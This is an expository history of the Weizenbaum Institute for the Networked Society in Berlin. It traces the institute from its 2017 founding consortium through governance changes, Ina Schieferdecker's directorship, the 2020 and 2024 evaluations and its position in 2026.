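The seven partners' cooperation agreement took effect in November 2017 and covered the appointment of directors, joint publications, and the rights to data and results. Rules of procedure followed in February 2018 and defined what each committee could decide. According to the Weizenbaum Institute, the three directors met the head of the administrative office every week, and the principal investigators joined them once a month.

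Three other bodies began work in 2018. An advisory board of people from research, business and society first met in June. The scientific council, an internal body representing every staff group from principal investigators to student assistants, followed in October. The board of trustees, which advised the directors on strategy, first met in November.

The first employees moved into the building on Hardenbergstraße on 22 January 2018, while builders were still converting the other side of the rented space. By September the institute had 120 employees: 19 heads of research groups, 54 doctoral researchers, about 30 student assistants and 17 administrative staff. The plan announced at the opening was for only 40 doctoral researchers. A year later it had 183 employees.

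By late 2019 the institute also had 43 network partners, including the trade union IG Metall, Wikimedia Deutschland and the newspaper Der Tagesspiegel. Two of the ten business partners were organizations for software quality, which was Schieferdecker's field. She may have brought them in, but the institute did not say who recruited each partner. Some of the early partnerships never led to a concrete project.

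In October 2018 Schieferdecker co-signed the preface to the first annual report, in which the directors and the head of the office presented "a full-fledged scientific institute". It had the staff, building and committees of one, but legally it was still a joint project.

### Seven employers under one roof

The consortium was an internal partnership under German law, which exists only between its members and cannot act towards outsiders in its own name. The institute therefore could not apply for research grants, and each researcher had a contract with one of the seven partners. Researchers had no common email addresses, and two doctoral researchers in the same office might be on different pay scales, use different computer systems and turn to different staff councils.

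Money was just as hard to share, because the BMBF paid each partner separately and nobody could move funds between them. If a group needed equipment, the directors had to ask that group's own university for help, even when another university had money left over. The Kommission zur Evaluierung des Weizenbaum-Instituts reported that the bid the founding directors inherited had budgeted very tightly for the central office, because the people who wrote it expected the partners to supply the infrastructure.

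The arrangement let the institute start at once with the partners' existing administrations and research facilities. An independent body would have had to build its own administration, which one person the evaluators interviewed thought would have been laborious and risky. The partners' choice was probably reasonable for the first few years, but it left the directors responsible for an institute whose budget and staff they did not control.

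### The handover and Schieferdecker's move to the ministry

On 1 April 2019 a board of seven directors, one for each partner, replaced the founding directors. Herbert Zech, who held the new law professorship at Humboldt-Universität, became managing director. By the time of the evaluation, four of the five universities had filled their new professorships. Hanna Krasnova represented the fifth, Potsdam, as interim director.

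Emmer and Metzger gave up their places to the new professors from their universities. Technische Universität also had a new professor on the board, Bettina Berendt, but Schieferdecker also worked for Fraunhofer FOKUS. She stayed on the board until November 2019, and the commission noted that Manfred Hauswirth filled Fraunhofer's seat after she moved to the BMBF. She therefore almost certainly held that seat from April to November, although the commission did not say so explicitly. That would make her the only founding director who also served on the permanent board.

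At the ministry she became director general for technological sovereignty and innovation. She had also used "sovereignty" to describe the institute's general topic, but in her new title it mainly meant a country's ability to develop and control important technologies itself. The commission gave no date for the move, so November 2019 is certain only as the month she left the board.

It is unclear whether her directorate dealt with the institute's funding. The head of a different directorate, for policy issues, strategy and digital change, represented the BMBF on the board of trustees, but that does not establish which part of the ministry managed the grant.

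### How the commission worked in 2020

The BMBF needed an evaluation before it could extend the funding beyond the third year. The 11 commissioners included professors, a data protection commissioner, a trade unionist and a representative of the digital industry. They drew on documents, 34 interviews conducted in summer 2019 with people inside and outside the institute, the institute's report on itself, and a visit in January 2020. Most of the data date from November 2019 or earlier, so the evaluation covers the founding directors' term and roughly the first eight months of the new board.

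The commissioners warned that two years were too short for the institute to have reached its goals, so they asked only whether it was likely to reach them in the medium term. The usual measures, such as publications, outside grants and completed doctorates, meant little at this stage, but the commission wanted to give them much more weight in a second evaluation.

### Publications

The institute listed 117 publications in its first annual report and 235 in its second. Peer-reviewed journal articles rose from 26 to 47. Output varied widely between groups, from three to 27 publications in the second year. Only 17 publications involved more than one partner institution.

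The evaluators looked more closely at one publication from each of the 20 groups, choosing the first peer-reviewed article listed or, if there was none, the first publication of any kind. Most authors gave their university as their affiliation, not the Weizenbaum Institute. Only six of the 20 papers had any citations in Google Scholar, and none had more than nine.

The low citation counts are weak evidence, because many of the papers were only months old. The missing affiliations matter more, because the papers' age doesn't explain them and a reader of one of these articles might never learn that the institute existed. The omission is understandable, because the universities employed the authors.

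The sample also suggests that some of the 235 publications counted may be work that the researchers would have done without the institute. The paper for the group on data as payment was a comment on a trademark case, and the one for the education group was about autonomy in industrial production systems. The paper from Schieferdecker's group on the Internet of Things, which she wrote with four co-authors, fitted better. It was about who governs the data that cities collect, and it had "sovereignty" in its title.

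### Work across disciplines

Schieferdecker had wanted engineers, lawyers and social scientists to work in the same teams. This largely happened within the research groups, even between fields as distant as design and law, but cooperation between groups was weaker. Interviewees described practical difficulties, and one suspected that the institute had too many groups with too little in common. Some feared that the groups would drift apart. Some researchers also came to the shared building far more often than others.

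Part of the problem lay outside the institute. Universities appoint professors by discipline, and the leading journals are organized the same way. A young lawyer who spends a year learning to work with computer scientists may produce an original paper that no law faculty knows how to judge. The commission accepted that researchers will publish less while they find a common language.

The commission was noticeably more positive in its concluding chapter, where it praised cooperation within and between teams and said researchers actively practised interdisciplinarity. The commissioners based this judgement mainly on their visit in January 2020. A visit lets evaluators question people directly, but staff whose funding depends on the result have a strong incentive to make a good impression. The anonymous interviews are probably more reliable about everyday problems, though the visit probably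 gave a better sense of how motivated the researchers were.

### Advice to politicians and distance from industry

The founding directors sought out policymakers. In January 2019 two of them held a colloquium on digital commons at the BMBF, and in February founding directors spoke about data protection and the data economy at the institute's first evening for parliamentarians. The commission did not name the two directors who held the colloquium, but Schieferdecker had argued for digital commons in 2018.

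The institute's researchers also produced more written advice, going from two texts in the first reporting year to ten statements and studies in the second, plus four papers for the WBGU, on which Schieferdecker sat. But members of the institute complained that the BMBF had not consulted them on its new digital strategy, and people in politics hoped for more advice than some of the staff wanted to give. Most people at the institute seemed to prefer an independent research institute to a think tank.

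The institute did no contract research because public money covered its costs, and several interviewees valued this independence. The arrangement suited Schieferdecker's idea that researchers should open up options while industry builds and runs the systems. But the funding made the institute heavily dependent on one ministry, and the commission advised it to keep discussing expectations with its funder.

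Contact with industry was the least developed part of her plan. The commission found exchange with business much weaker than exchange with politics and limited to a few groups. Even eco, an association of internet companies with a seat on the advisory board, had almost no contact with the institute.

### What the commission concluded

The commission recommended funding for the fourth and fifth years. It rated the research as very good overall, though quality varied between groups and few other scholars had yet taken up the work. It also said that the institute had not yet become *the* German internet institute, the central source of scientific ideas for public debate, but that nobody could expect this so early.

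Its main criticism concerned direction. The commissioners saw three conflicts that the institute had to settle:

- basic research or practical advice
- freedom for the groups or stronger direction by the board
- close ties to the seven partners or independence from them

The commission thought the institute had moved further towards basic research than the bid intended, perhaps without meaning to. Schieferdecker, a founding director, had herself called it "a basic research institute", so she at least did not see this emphasis as an accident. The commission was concerned partly because basic research put the institute in competition with older centres such as the Oxford Internet Institute, while its closeness to politics and society could have set it apart.

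The second conflict was partly about the principal investigators who had worked on the bid and were still overseeing groups when the new directors arrived. The commission could not tell who had the final say on strategy.

The commission also found that the institute had not developed the concept of "self-determination" enough to unify the programme. It suggested distinguishing the self-determination of individuals, groups, organizations and states, and examining how these relate. Schieferdecker had named similar levels in speaking about sovereignty, but she had not explained how they relate either. On sustainability, another of her themes, the commissioners saw no clear strategy and thought that researchers had paid too little attention to the energy digital technology consumes.

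To give the institute a stronger common identity, the evaluators recommended uniform email addresses and the same institute name on every publication. These small measures would have dealt directly with the problem in the sample of papers.

### A legal body and four research areas

The partners had already begun to change the institute's structure. In December 2019, a month after Schieferdecker left the board, they founded a registered association, the Weizenbaum-Institut e. V. At first the association only supported the research, for example by coordinating the consortium and organizing events. In 2022 most of the research moved into the association, and from September of that year the institute could apply for grants in its own name.

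The research programme changed at the same time. The first agenda had been designed for five years. When it ran out in 2022, the institute replaced its six research areas with four. The board had been planning to merge areas since at least the 2020 evaluation, although under different headings. Each of the new areas is built around a conflict:

- digital technologies in society: participation or new inequalities
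- digital markets and public debate on platforms: the common good or economic pressures
- the organization of knowledge: openness or exclusivity
- digital infrastructure in democracies: security or freedom

Researchers from different fields can find a shared problem more easily in the conflicts than in a broad subject heading. For example, if a platform wants to remove terrorist videos automatically, a computer scientist can measure how many harmless videos the filter blocks, a lawyer can say which of those errors violate free speech, and a political scientist can study who controls the filter. All three are weighing security against freedom, so their findings are relevant to the same decision.

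Neither of Schieferdecker's groups exists under its old name, but some of their work continued. Milagros Miceli, who worked in the group on criticality, now helps lead a group on data, algorithmic systems and ethics. Martin Schüßler, from the same group, completed a doctorate in 2025 with a thesis that used human participants to test explanations of image recognition systems.

### The Science Council's opinion of 2024

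In May 2022 the state of Berlin, also acting for the federal government and Brandenburg, asked the Science Council to evaluate the institute. The council advises Germany's federal and state governments on research. A working group visited in November 2023, and the council adopted its opinion on 19 April 2024.

The Wissenschaftsrat's *Stellungnahme zum Weizenbaum-Institut für die vernetzte Gesellschaft* (2024) was much more confident about the results than the 2020 commission could be. The council called the institute's development impressive, its research high in quality and many of its publications very well received. It reported that policymakers greatly valued the institute's advice, and mentioned work for several German states and joint projects with local authorities. On this evidence, the institute had become useful to policymakers, as Schieferdecker and the other founding directors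 had wanted, though most of the progress came after their term.

The council's verdict on joint work was more mixed. It praised some very innovative collaborations between fields that had previously had little contact. It found a strong commitment to such exchange in the first two research areas, on society and on platforms, and advised the other two to set up forums for it. Joint work was therefore still a weakness, though less so than in 2019.

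The council also wanted a clearer long-term profile. The directors planned to revise the research programme every five years to keep up with technology. The council accepted the idea but asked which themes and services would last beyond each revision. It recommended that the institute always plan at least five years ahead. Otherwise, doctoral students who start in the fourth year of a programme could see their topic dropped before they finish.

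The council urged the partners to complete the move to an independent institute and define responsibilities more clearly. It also wanted equal pay for all doctoral researchers funded by the institute, whatever their university. The 2020 commission had made similar points, so the problem of the seven employers was still not fully solved four years later, even with a new legal body.

According to the council's figures for 2022, the BMBF supplied €11.1 million of the institute's €12.3 million in public funding. Researchers raised another €1.7 million in outside grants, 80% of it also from the federal government and only 6.4% from business, so the institute was still independent of industry but relied on the state for almost all its funding.

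### The institute in 2026

At the beginning of 2026 the institute was a registered association with the seven founding partners as its members. According to the Weizenbaum-Institut's *Jahresbericht 2025*, the association employed the researchers of ten of the 16 research groups, while the other six were still based at partner institutions. The aim is to bring all of them into the association. Fraunhofer FOKUS handed over a group in October 2025.

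A four-member executive board now runs the institute, and the seven directors advise it. The directors are the same seven people as in early 2020, after Hauswirth had succeeded Schieferdecker. This has given the institute continuity, but the 2017 jury liked the bid partly because new appointments to the board could bring in new ideas.

The institute had 173 employees at the end of 2025, not counting principal investigators, and 120 of them were researchers. It had 183 employees in September 2019, although the two counts may not cover exactly the same groups of staff. The association spent almost €9 million in 2025, and 90% of that was federal money. Researchers published 277 scholarly works that year, along with 17 policy papers, discussion papers and expert opinions.

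The federal research ministry, which now has a different name and remit, approved the last phase of project funding in July 2025, to run until October 2027. The institute hopes that the federal government, Berlin and Brandenburg will then fund it jointly and permanently. The Wissenschaftsrat found in 2024 that the institute undoubtedly met the conditions for this. The institute planned to finish a budget and a research programme for 2028 onwards in the second half of 2026, and then submit them to its board of trustees.
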